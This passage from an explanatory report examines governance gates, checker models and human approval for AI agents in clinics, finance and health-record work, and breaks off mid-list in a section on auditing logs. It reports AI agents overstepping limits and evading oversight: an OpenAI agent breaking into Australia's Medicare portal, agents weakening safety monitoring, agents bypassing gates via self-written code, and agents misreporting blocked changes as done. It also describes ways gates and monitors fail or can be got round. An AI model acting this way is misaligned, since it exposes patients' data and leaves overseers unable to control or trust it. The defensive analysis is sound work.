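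The conversation mattered more than the checklist. When Kang and colleagues hid it from a version of the checker that had only the policy, the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change. They also give a mathematical reason why a decider needs the history. Let p(H, A) be the probability that call A complies with the policy, given the history H. A decider that receives only the call has to give it the same score whatever came before. Compared with a decider that also has the history, its average squared error is larger by at least

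E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]

Suppose the clinic's agent proposes the same email to the patient's employer many times, half of them after a nurse has approved it and half without approval. Then p is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, and the variance is ¼. The best score a decider without the history can give is 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin, while a decider with the history makes no error.

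Kang and colleagues count 29 of the 43 airline requirements as dependent on the conversation or on earlier tool results, and treat this as a reason to use a language model. However, the theorem shows only that whatever makes the decision needs that history. A fixed rule can use it too if the layer records the relevant facts, as Yu and colleagues' gate does with customers' confirmations. A checker model is most useful when the relevant fact can be worded in too many ways, or is too open-ended, for a rule to recognise.

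The checker both rejected valid actions and approved invalid ones. In one airline task, a customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the checker rejected this because it wasn't the single word "yes". The agent passed that task in all four attempts without the checker and in one of four with it. In another task, the checker accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, but the booking system refused the payment because the balance was too low. When simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, the agent got 87.5% of refusal tasks right in all four attempts, down from 100% but still above the 75% without a checker.

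PolicyGuard slows agents down but adds little expense. Yu and colleagues, whose company makes a competing product, built their own version of PolicyGuard and found that airline tasks took 37.1 seconds with it, 74% longer than the 21.3 seconds they took with the company's own gate. Tasks took 20.1 seconds with no gate. Task success was about the same with PolicyGuard as with the company's gate. Kang and colleagues' own measurements were fairly similar, with the checker adding 40% to running time with GPT-5.4, 49% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 66% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It cost between one and two cents per task with Claude and about a cent or less with the others.

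A smaller checker, GPT-5.4 mini, removed almost all the delay for GPT-5.4 but halved the 12-point gain. Checking more often is much slower. *PolicyGuide* (2026), in which a checker steers the agent through the whole conversation, takes more than five times as long as an unguarded agent.

An extra ten seconds does not matter for an insurer's form that will sit in a queue for days. Accuracy is a more serious concern than the delay. In the Charité hospital's radiology experiment, a checker model reduced serious errors only modestly, and most of the blocks were unnecessary.

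### How people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users before running most commands. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users approve them without reading. To test whether people read the requests, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm, gave them coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's checker model blocked 89% of the same commands.

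The testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the checker the default, and it benefits when customers let its agents run for longer. The testers were also working on an invented project, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. A doctor about to sign a form has more reason to read it. Still, the gap is so large that closing it would take a great deal of extra care.

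The checker's 89% also applies to commands that were plainly dangerous. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 ambiguous requests, where it was unclear how far the user's permission went. The checker missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, often because the agent made the change by editing a file. This is a second-hand account, and the test probably used an earlier version of the checker. But the surgeon's report is much closer to an ambiguous request than to a dangerous command, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

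Letting people write their own rules doesn't necessarily help. In a user study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants decided in advance which kinds of action an agent could take freely and which it had to ask about. They saw fewer requests for actions that went beyond the task, but approved more of them. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, the participants had personally approved 133. They blocked less than people who wrote no rules and answered each request.

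Medicine has dealt with this problem for much longer. Prescribing software warns doctors about drugs that may interact, and doctors can usually override the warning. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a recent narrative review, finds override rates above 90% for these alerts across different health systems and record software. An override is often correct, since many alerts don't matter for the particular patient. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that repeated false alarms make overriding automatic, so clinicians miss the alerts that could prevent harm. The narrative review attributes alert fatigue to the system as well as to individual clinicians, citing the number of alerts and how specific they are.

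*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a hospital study, shows how much the form of an alert matters. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2%, and reminders 1%. The three levels covered different kinds of problem, so the form of the alert may not explain all of the difference. But more than 52,000 reminders stopped only 517 prescriptions, and someone had to dismiss nearly all the other reminders. If the clinic's gate only needs to inform someone, an entry in a daily report would be better than a hold.

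### An approval that means something

A reviewer can judge an agent's action only by what the approval request shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request displayed a command without showing what it would do to the files. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

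For the surgeon's report, the doctor should see the insurer's name, its original question and the pages to be sent, with the antidepressant passage marked. She should also see the handbook sentence that caused the hold and the deadline. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should show whether the user could recover from the action, with stronger warnings when recovery would be difficult. Sending this report can't be undone, because the clinic can't make the insurer forget what it has read.

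She needs more choices than yes and no. The most useful one is probably "send page 2 only", which would create a new version for her to approve. As with the insurer's form, her approval should cover only the exact version she saw. For sensitive changes, *LEANGUARD* requires both an independent review of the content and a new confirmation that can be used only once.

The layer also needs to record what a refusal covers. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests. The agent then carried on with a different approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. If the doctor refuses to send the report, the layer should record that this information may not go to this insurer. Otherwise the agent could paste the same passage into the form's free-text box.

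The layer also has to protect the reviewer from repeated requests by the agent. In the simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker who could send unlimited requests always got a harmful one approved eventually. Limiting the number of requests reduced the success rate only to between 45% and 60%. The clinic could also suspend the agent's task after a second refusal.

The organisation is responsible for giving whoever decides these cases enough authority and time. A receptionist can't effectively check a doctor's request to send a file without the power to refuse it, and a doctor can't check it properly with eleven other requests open between patients.

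The clinic can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by copying Anthropic's experiment. The layer could occasionally show a reviewer an invented request that is plainly wrong and can't take effect. If the reviewers approve most of these, their approval of a real request is weak evidence that it is sound.

### Five hours or twenty

The number of holds largely determines how much care each one gets. If agents propose N actions a day, the gate holds a share h of them and each review takes t minutes, the daily work in hours is

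N × h × t / 60

For an organisation with 2,000 actions a day, a gate that holds 5% of them and reviews of three minutes, this is

2,000 × 0.05 × 3 / 60 = 5 hours

One person could do this in five hours, which is most of a working day. If the gate holds 20%, the 400 reviews would take 20 hours and need four such people. An organisation that doesn't hire them is likely to squeeze the 400 reviews into the original five hours, leaving 45 seconds for each, which isn't long enough to read a surgeon's report.

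Even 100 reviews a day may be too many for one person. Anthropic's testers were at their worst after 50 requests, and this reviewer would reach that number halfway through the day. Two people each reviewing for half the day would be better than one reviewing all day. Holds also tend to arrive in bunches, such as when a batch of forms is due on a Friday, so an average of five hours can still mean missed deadlines.

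There is another reason to hold fewer actions. The expected benefit of a review is roughly

p × c × L

where p is the probability that the action is wrong, c is the probability that the reviewer notices and L is the harm it would do. Each extra hold costs three minutes, but it also lowers c for all the others. If c falls from 17% to 5%, as it did for Anthropic's testers, each review is worth less than a third of what it was. Adding holds for trivial actions can therefore make an organisation less safe.

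Holds are easiest to remove for actions that can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, cut approval requests by 84%. The clinic could similarly let the agent write drafts freely and hold only the step that commits or sends them.

Another option is for a person to approve the agent's whole plan. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. The higher figure suggests that people read the plans, though plans may also give them more to disagree with. Approving a plan can't replace approving the surgeon's report, because the plan might say only "attach supporting documents".

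### Matching the decider to the action

The choice depends mainly on whether staff can undo the action, how much harm it could do and whether a clear rule applies. At the clinic, it might look like this:

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Harm if wrong | Is the rule clear? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a note for staff | Yes | Low | No | Acting model, with spot checks |
| Send a reminder to the patient's confirmed address | No | Low | Yes | Fixed rule allows it |
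| Change a diagnosis | Only if someone notices | High | Yes | Fixed rule refuses it |
| Answer a patient's question about parking | No | Low | No | Checker model, or a person if it objects |
| Close a follow-up | Only if someone notices | High | Partly | Nurse |
| Attach the surgeon's report | No | High | No | Treating doctor |

A clear rule should take priority over any model's assessment. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first applies rules that refuse actions, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. A checker model could run before that last step and approve some of the low-harm cases. For the last two actions in the table, it should be able to add an objection but not approve the action. Wrongly approving the surgeon's report would disclose a patient's psychiatric history, whereas a mistaken objection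 would take a few minutes of the doctor's time.

Rules and models can also work together on a single decision. In *Sapien* (2026), a fixed rule can include one condition that a language model judges. These conditions added an average of 1.4 to 3.5 seconds per task on AgentDojo, depending on the model. The clinic could use a rule to hold every attachment meant for the insurer and have a model mark the passages that have nothing to do with the knee for the doctor. She would still have to read the rest in case the model had missed one.

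Commercial agents rarely offer this much choice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five of them and found that the only alternative to frequent approval requests was often a checker model that users had little or no control over. An organisation that wants to choose who decides which cases will probably have to build that into the gate.

The division between rules and human judgment can change as cases accumulate. If the doctor has removed the medication history from twenty surgeon's reports in a row, she has in effect made a rule. The clinic could write it down, have her sign it, and let the gate send insurers a standard letter about the knee instead of the report. She would then review only the requests for which the letter isn't enough.

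## How do these layers fail?

A gate can work as designed and still fail to prevent harm, because its guarantees depend on conditions it doesn't control. Relevant actions have to reach it, its rules have to be current, and the facts it uses have to be true. It also has to be running, and staff have to leave it switched on. When several agents share the work, the gate needs enough information about who asked for what.

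### Actions that never reach the gate

If someone at the clinic once saved the password for the insurer's portal in a shared folder that the agent can read, the agent could file a form directly instead of sending it through the gate as usual, and the decision log would contain no trace of it. The clinic can prevent this by letting only the layer hold credentials, though old passwords are hard to find. It can also compare the record system's own history with the decision log, since a change without a matching decision must have come by another route, but this finds the gap only after someone or something has used it.

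Agents that can write and run code have many more ways around the gate. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes its own email-sending function and so bypasses the email tool that the gate covers. Even when a script does go through the gate, it arrives as a single action. The gate can allow or refuse the whole script, but it doesn't receive a separate request for a message the script sends while running.

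One possible remedy is to run the script in a closed environment that submits each operation to the gate individually. Kaptein and colleagues consider this the natural solution but say the engineering is unsolved. Their framework also compares a digital fingerprint of the agent with its registered version at the start of each task, but this would miss changes the agent makes later in the task. A clinic that needs only forms, emails and record updates would do better with an agent that cannot run code.

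If another company runs the agent, the clinic may be able to detect violations in the logs but not block them. Agents can also interfere with the controls around them. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website. The site belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* describes it as the first publicly disclosed case of an agent accessing a government website without human instruction.

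Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time, and retrieved both public and non-public data. (Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.)

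OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had needed no account or password. It had read parts of the server's internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, deleted anything or kept a way to regain access. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese giving a similar, provisional assessment about personal information.

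Disclosure took nearly three months. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia's public address for security tips, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and Albanese announced it in late September.

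The public record identifies only some of the missing controls. According to Information Age, the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that the unauthorised access happened during internal training and evaluation. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that OpenAI had since added monitoring so that staff could immediately stop training if a model used the internet in a way it shouldn't. That monitoring was therefore absent or inadequate in June. OpenAI did have records of the run, but it found the breach only when it reviewed past runs in August, too late to stop it.

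A gate between the agent and the internet might have prevented the breach, but a list of permitted websites might not have been enough. The portal is a public source of medical statistics, so a sensible list for this task could easily have included it. The gate would have had to check both the address and what the agent sent there. The agent's move from one source to another also fits a warning from Kaptein and colleagues that restrictions can push agents onto paths nobody anticipated. A layer could suspend a task after several failed attempts to access a source, though it would also interrupt agents that had only found a few broken links.

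The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that government procedures designed for malicious attacks weren't suited to an incident of this kind. According to Ofonagoro's *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026), the government backed the review's 18 recommendations in November. A clinic could have the same problem on a smaller scale if its software supplier reported a runaway agent to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends.

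### Outdated rules and false facts

Suppose the clinic's gate accepts approvals from three named doctors, and one of them leaves in May. If nobody updates the list or closes her account, the gate will still accept approvals under her name in June. The clinic could link the list to its staff register and give every rule an owner and an expiry date. But it must also decide what happens if the owner misses that date. Letting the rule lapse removes its protection, while refusing everything the rule covered stops the insurer's forms.

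Missing rules are harder to notice, since they cause no refusals. Some are errors in translating the policy, and others concern things its writers never considered. The clinic can look for them by having someone who knows the policy read a sample of the actions the gate allowed, but this often misses rare mistakes. If one allowed action in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain no wrong ones about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

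In the framework from Kaptein and colleagues, a rule change applies to every agent immediately, so a bad new rule affects all of them at once. Rules with uncalibrated scores can also block ordinary actions in combination, even when none would do so alone, and Kaptein and colleagues say no tools yet exist for finding such rules. The clinic can restore the previous rules from an old version, but it can't recall an email that has already gone out.

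A gate can also apply a correct rule to a false fact. If a receptionist records one patient's consent under another patient with the same surname, the gate will find the consent it requires and let the email through. Checking where the consent came from doesn't reveal the mistake, because the entry is authorised. Checking a second source helps only if it is independent of the first, and many aren't. For example, the clinic's patient portal may show the same consent only because it copies the record every night.

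The gate is itself a trusted source, so an attacker who took control of it could approve forbidden actions. A separate system that compares completed actions with human approvals could catch some of these, if different people administer it.

### When the gate is down

A hospital might use an agent to monitor laboratory results and page the doctor on call when a result is dangerous. Suppose a blood test shows a potassium level high enough to stop the patient's heart. The agent proposes the page, but the gate's server has crashed. If the layer fails closed, no page goes out, and the patient could die even though no one broke a rule. If it fails open, the page goes out, but any other action the agent proposes before the server is back also goes through, such as a change of medication for the wrong patient.

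The choice should therefore depend on the action. Let q be the probability that an unchecked action is wrong, L the harm a wrong action does, and D the harm of stopping a right one. Failing open does less harm on average if

q × L < (1 − q) × D

When a governance layer stops working, it can fail open, which lets every action through, or fail closed, which blocks them all. If one in 50 of an agent's pages to doctors is wrong, failing closed is better only if a wrong page does more than 49 times as much harm as a missing one. A wrong page wakes a doctor for nothing, so pages should fail open. An insurer's form due next week should fail closed, because waiting until morning does almost no harm and a wrong submission is hard to undo.

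The hospital can't set q from its records of normal days alone, because an attacker might cause the outage to get an action past the gate. Only actions that an attacker could do little damage with should fail open. A page with fixed wording to a fixed list of doctors would qualify, but a free-text message to any phone number would not.

Kaptein and colleagues argue that failing closed is the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees. They recommend backup systems, constant monitoring of the gate and time limits that end in refusal. This default is sensible, but the potassium result shows that it needs exceptions, which someone with clinical authority should approve in advance. A backup copy of the gate also won't help if it loads the same faulty update as the original, because both will fail together.

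Another option is to stop the agent and pass its work to people. When the gate goes down, an alarm alerts the night nurse, who reads the results and phones the doctor herself. This avoids both the missed page and the unchecked agent, but only if the nurse has time to do the work and still remembers how. After a year in which the agent has handled every result, the hospital shouldn't assume that she does, so it should practise the handover as it practises fire evacuations.

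### Emergency access

Sometimes the gate correctly holds an action that a patient urgently needs. Hospital record systems often have an override for such cases, known as "breaking the glass". A clinician declares an emergency, gives a reason and gets access at once, and someone else reviews the decision later.

The clinic could add the same function to its gate. Suppose the emergency department again needs the knee patient's list of medicines while the doctor is away, but this time the deputy doesn't answer the phone either. Another nurse declares an emergency, names the patient and the recipient, and enters a reason. The gate releases only that list and alerts the privacy manager, who reviews the case the next working day.

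Only a person should be able to declare an emergency. An agent that could do so would have a way around every rule, and an attacker could easily use a planted instruction to claim that a life was at risk. Emergency access should also expire quickly, and the decision log should keep running throughout. For outages, the clinic needs a procedure that doesn't depend on the gate, such as a phone call and a written note.

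Later review can deter misuse, but it can't retrieve the list. It also works only while emergencies are rare, because a manager can look carefully at three cases a month but probably not at 300. If staff keep declaring emergencies over the same form, the ordinary rule for that form is probably too strict. The review has to be fair, since a nurse who expects punishment for an honest mistake may hesitate to declare an emergency when a patient needs help.

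### Pressure to loosen the rules

Most of the blocks in the Charité radiology experiment were unnecessary. Staff who face such blocks every day can get their work done by asking for a broader permission, approving every hold without reading it, or letting the agent use a colleague's login. Using a colleague's login takes the agent's actions outside the gate, so a rule that is too strict can give less protection than a looser one.

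The field evidence that unnecessary blocks lead staff to loosen a gate is indirect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who had switched on automatic approval, and FINRA found brokers exempting types of order from their risk checks, but both groups may have had other reasons. The closest parallel is doctors overriding drug alerts by habit after repeated false alarms. None of this evidence measures how often staff loosen a gate around an agent in regulated work.

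The clinic can reduce the pressure by counting unnecessary blocks for each rule and fixing the worst rules first. Whether to drop a rule also depends on what it guards. A rule that is right in only one refusal out of 20 may be worth keeping for large payments but not for appointment reminders. Temporary exceptions should expire automatically, though a manager can still make one effectively permanent by renewing it every week.

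### Requests that pass between agents

Suppose the knee patient asks the clinic's reception agent to move an appointment, and that agent passes part of the job to a second agent with wider access to records. If the gate receives only the second agent's identity, it will apply that agent's permissions to a patient's request. It may also have no record that she agreed to share only her dates.

Tallam's rule for chains of delegation would prevent this only if each request carries the identity of the person who started the task and the limits on it. Restrictions also have to travel back with the results. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that the first agent inherit at least the highest sensitivity level of anything the second agent read, along with any information-barrier tags. Otherwise, the first agent could receive a summary of a psychiatric note and email it as if it had read only the calendar.

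They leave open how much more should pass back, and whether a violation by the second agent should count against the first. Inherited restrictions, like accumulating labels, will cause more unnecessary blocks. The method works only where one organisation controls both agents. If the clinic's agent delegates to the insurer's, neither gate has the other's history, and the two organisations have to agree on what to exchange and who is liable.

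### When no agent is responsible for the whole

A team can fail even if every agent keeps its identity and stays within its permissions. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study, and all the agents used its Claude models.

In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a perfect program would have had to treat 27 of them to catch 95%, for an average cost of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the safety target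 and the cost limit. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on another task, therefore does not reliably predict how a team will behave.

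Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they noticed. The table gives the estimated improvement over an ordinary team across all five models, before and after accounting for those three behaviours.

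| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught | Improvement those behaviours don't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not significant) | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead was one of the coding agents, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a set of requirements that the manager agent wrote before dividing up the work. It seems to have helped by making each agent more cautious, although it didn't make them test more or notice more problems. Using both was the most reliable remedy, but on the news task Opus 4.6 was still eight points behind a single agent. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably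 help, even when their instructions emphasised safety.

The explanation is less certain than the gap itself. A language model classified the agents' behaviour from transcripts, and the analysis shows an association that may not be entirely causal. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The remedies also led to higher costs or fewer views, because the tasks were built to make safety conflict with those goals.

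A gate wouldn't have caught this failure, because an agent that ignores a problem outside its assignment doesn't propose a forbidden action. Strict roles may even encourage agents to ignore such problems. At the clinic, one agent could file the knee patient's form, another email her and a third update her record, all correctly, without any of them checking that someone had booked her physiotherapy.

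A safety lead agent could check the whole case, but letting it change any part of the case would conflict with the principle of least privilege. The clinic could instead let the agent read the whole case and hold any step, and leave corrections to a named nurse. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, and their lead agent may have worked partly because it could fix problems itself.

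## What do regulators require, and what evidence can the layer give them?

Regulators make three kinds of demand on the work that agents now do. They prohibit certain acts, such as telling a patient's employer about her medication without her permission. They require a competent person to supervise the work and be able to step in. They also expect an organisation to be able to show afterwards what happened. A gate can enforce many prohibitions, but someone still has to supervise it, and it provides evidence only if it keeps good records.

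Most of the relevant rules are older than AI agents, and none of the main ones prescribes a particular gate. The Market Access Rule comes closest because it requires automated checks, but brokers set their own limits.

| Source of the rules | Acts they forbid or limit | Supervision | Showing what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Conduct Authority (UK finance) | Causing customers foreseeable harm | Named senior managers answer for each area | Firms must be able to show how they control their systems |
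| FINRA and the SEC (US brokers) | Misleading messages, unchecked orders | A supervisory system with written procedures | Business records that nobody can change unnoticed |
| HIPAA (US patient data) | Disclosing more than the purpose needs | Regular review of activity in the clinic's systems | A record of that activity |
| 21 CFR Part 11 (US drug and device records) | Changes and signatures without authority | Trained staff and validated systems | A time-stamped history of every change |
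| EU AI Act (high-risk systems, from December 2027) | Putting a system into use without controlling its risks | People with the training and authority to intervene | Automatic logs |

### Banks and brokers

On 24 November 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, set out what it expects of companies that build or use agents. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026) applies existing obligations to agents, including the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime. The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to give customers the information they need, and the senior managers regime makes named executives accountable for defined parts of the business.

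*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) says that firms have to show they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates and which controls can manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations". A gate would provide control in real time, and so might low payment limits and a member of staff who can switch the agent off, but a monthly review of logs would not. The reference to stress suggests that a bank should also be ready to explain what its agents can do when the gate is down.

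Policy Authority's *AI Agent Governance* quotes the guidance as expecting senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks and provide effective oversight. It concludes that a limit that exists only on paper isn't a control. Policy Authority sells compliance software, so that reading suits its business, but the FCA raises a similar concern, noting that agents without strict access controls have got into sensitive systems even while pursuing legitimate aims.

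The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank must work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payments. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes separate advice to consumers, who can approve each transaction or let an agent work within limits they set in advance. A bank could enforce the approvals with a hold and the limits with a fixed rule.

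The FCA's examples of good and poor practice are on a separate page, *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October and updated on 1 December. They come from its supervision of firms, discussions with the industry and programmes for testing AI. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a repost of an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three areas they cover: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The examples help firms apply existing rules, so a bank that departs from one hasn't necessarily broken the law, though it should be able to explain why it did so.

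More detailed rules may not come soon. *The Mills Review*, an FCA study of AI in retail finance, observes that firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, but warns against rushing to write rules.

US brokers are in a similar position. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert reports that member firms are exploring agents for jobs ranging from writing software to executing trades. The risks Ruppert lists include agents that act beyond the user's intended authority and multi-step reasoning that is hard to trace. Ruppert states that these observations create no new requirements, and FINRA (2025) says the same of its December 2025 annual oversight report, which has a new section on generative AI. The binding duties come from older rules. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance, and SEC rules require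 brokers to keep their business communications. Both duties still apply when an agent writes the messages.

### Patient records

If the clinic is in the United States, it probably has to comply with the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard requires reasonable efforts to limit a disclosure to what is necessary for its purpose. The standard applies to the insurer's form because the form is a disclosure for payment. It doesn't apply to disclosures to another provider for treatment, so it wouldn't limit the list of medicines that the emergency department wanted. A gate that applied the standard to every outgoing message would be stricter than the law on the emergency department's request, where delay is most dangerous.

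For routine disclosures, such as the fields on the insurer's form, the clinic can adopt a standard procedure that fixes what it sends. For others, such as a request for the surgeon's report, it must set criteria and review each request individually. This is close to the division between a fixed rule and a doctor's decision. HIPAA doesn't specify whether software may carry out the individual review, and a clinic that left it to a checker model would be taking a legal risk as well as a medical one.

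The email to the knee patient's employer falls under a different requirement. The clinic generally needs her written authorisation to send health information to an employer, and can send only what she authorised. She agreed to share only her appointment dates, so the sentence about her medication would break the rule even if a nurse had approved it.

HIPAA also requires the clinic to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. The clinic can choose the format. An ordinary access log might be enough to show an inspector who opened a chart, but it wouldn't record why an agent opened it or what the agent then tried to send.

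The Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, is more specific. It applies to records that the agency's other regulations require, which excludes most of the clinic's ordinary work. But if the clinic joined a trial of a new knee implant, the rule would probably cover the data it entered in the trial's system. That system would need an audit trail that records the time of each entry, change and deletion, and keeps the old value visible. The trail has to last as long as the record.

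Part 11 also requires checks that only authorised people can sign or alter a record and, where appropriate, that steps happen in the permitted order. A gate could perform both checks. Each electronic signature must belong to one individual and show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as approval or authorship. So an agent may prepare a trial record for a doctor, but it shouldn't use her signature.

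### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their purpose. Its strictest duties short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's credit, price health insurance or decide which emergency patients to treat first. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems with purposes listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These duties may not apply to the clinic's agent, because the Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural tasks, provided they don't profile people.

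Four of the Act's articles matter most for a governance layer:

- **Article 9** requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the result throughout the system's life. A gate could be one of the measures.
- **Article 12** requires the system to be capable of logging events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor its operation. It prescribes detailed contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits.
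- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, resist the temptation to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it.
- **Article 26** covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It must follow the provider's instructions, give oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

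A gate that can hold actions for review provides part of what Article 14 requires. The rest depends on whether the reviewer is paying attention, which was in doubt for most participants in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

### Who is acting, and for whom?

All of these regimes assume that an organisation can tell who did what. But if an agent works through a doctor's login and the doctor denies having opened a chart, nobody can tell from the log which of them opened it.

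The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a proposal for UK finance that would give the person and the agent separate identities, so that a firm can verify both who granted the authority and who is using it. The authority should have limits, and the person should be able to withdraw it. The UK has no official definition of an agent's identity yet, and according to the proposal, competing private standards may not work together.

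In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a concept paper on how existing identity standards could apply to software agents. In it, the centre asks how an organisation can give an agent only the access it needs and link the agent's actions back to a human's authorisation. The paper is preparatory technical work and imposes no duties.

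Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gave more practical advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework recommends limiting an agent's tools and data before deployment, giving each agent its own identity, and defining when a person must approve an action, especially one that is hard to reverse. It also calls for organisations to make particular people responsible and to train staff who work with agents. Of the official documents, it probably comes closest to describing a governance layer, but a clinic that followed it would still have to check its national law.

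### What the decision log should contain

No regulator has published a standard format for a decision log, so the clinic has to work backwards from the questions an investigator might ask. Suppose the gate refused the agent's email to the knee patient's employer because the agent had read her chart. The entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry for the refused email |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 4,182, on 14 October at 10:42 |
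| Agent | The appointments agent and its software version, as identified by the platform |
| Person | The nurse who started the task |
| Proposed action | Send an email to the employer's address, with a reference to the exact text |
| Facts used | The agent had read the calendar, which the employer may see, and the chart, which the employer may not |
| Rule version | Outgoing messages, version 12 |
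| Decision | Refuse, because the employer may not see everything the agent had read |
| Approver | The nurse, for emails about appointment dates only |
| Actual result | No message left the mail server |

The last field has to come from the mail server, because agents sometimes report a blocked change as done. For an approved email, the log should distinguish "allowed", "sent" and "delivered", because the email can still fail after it passes the gate.

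The facts are the easiest field to neglect. Joshi and colleagues' prototype, for example, leaves out the details of the request.

### Replaying the refused email

In March, the patient discovers that her employer knows about her medication. She suspects the clinic, and an auditor comes to investigate. If R₁₂ is version 12 of the rule, a is the proposed action and f is the set of facts the gate used, the logged decision d should satisfy

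d = R₁₂(a, f)

The auditor can check this in five steps:

1. She verifies that nobody has altered entry 4,182 since October.
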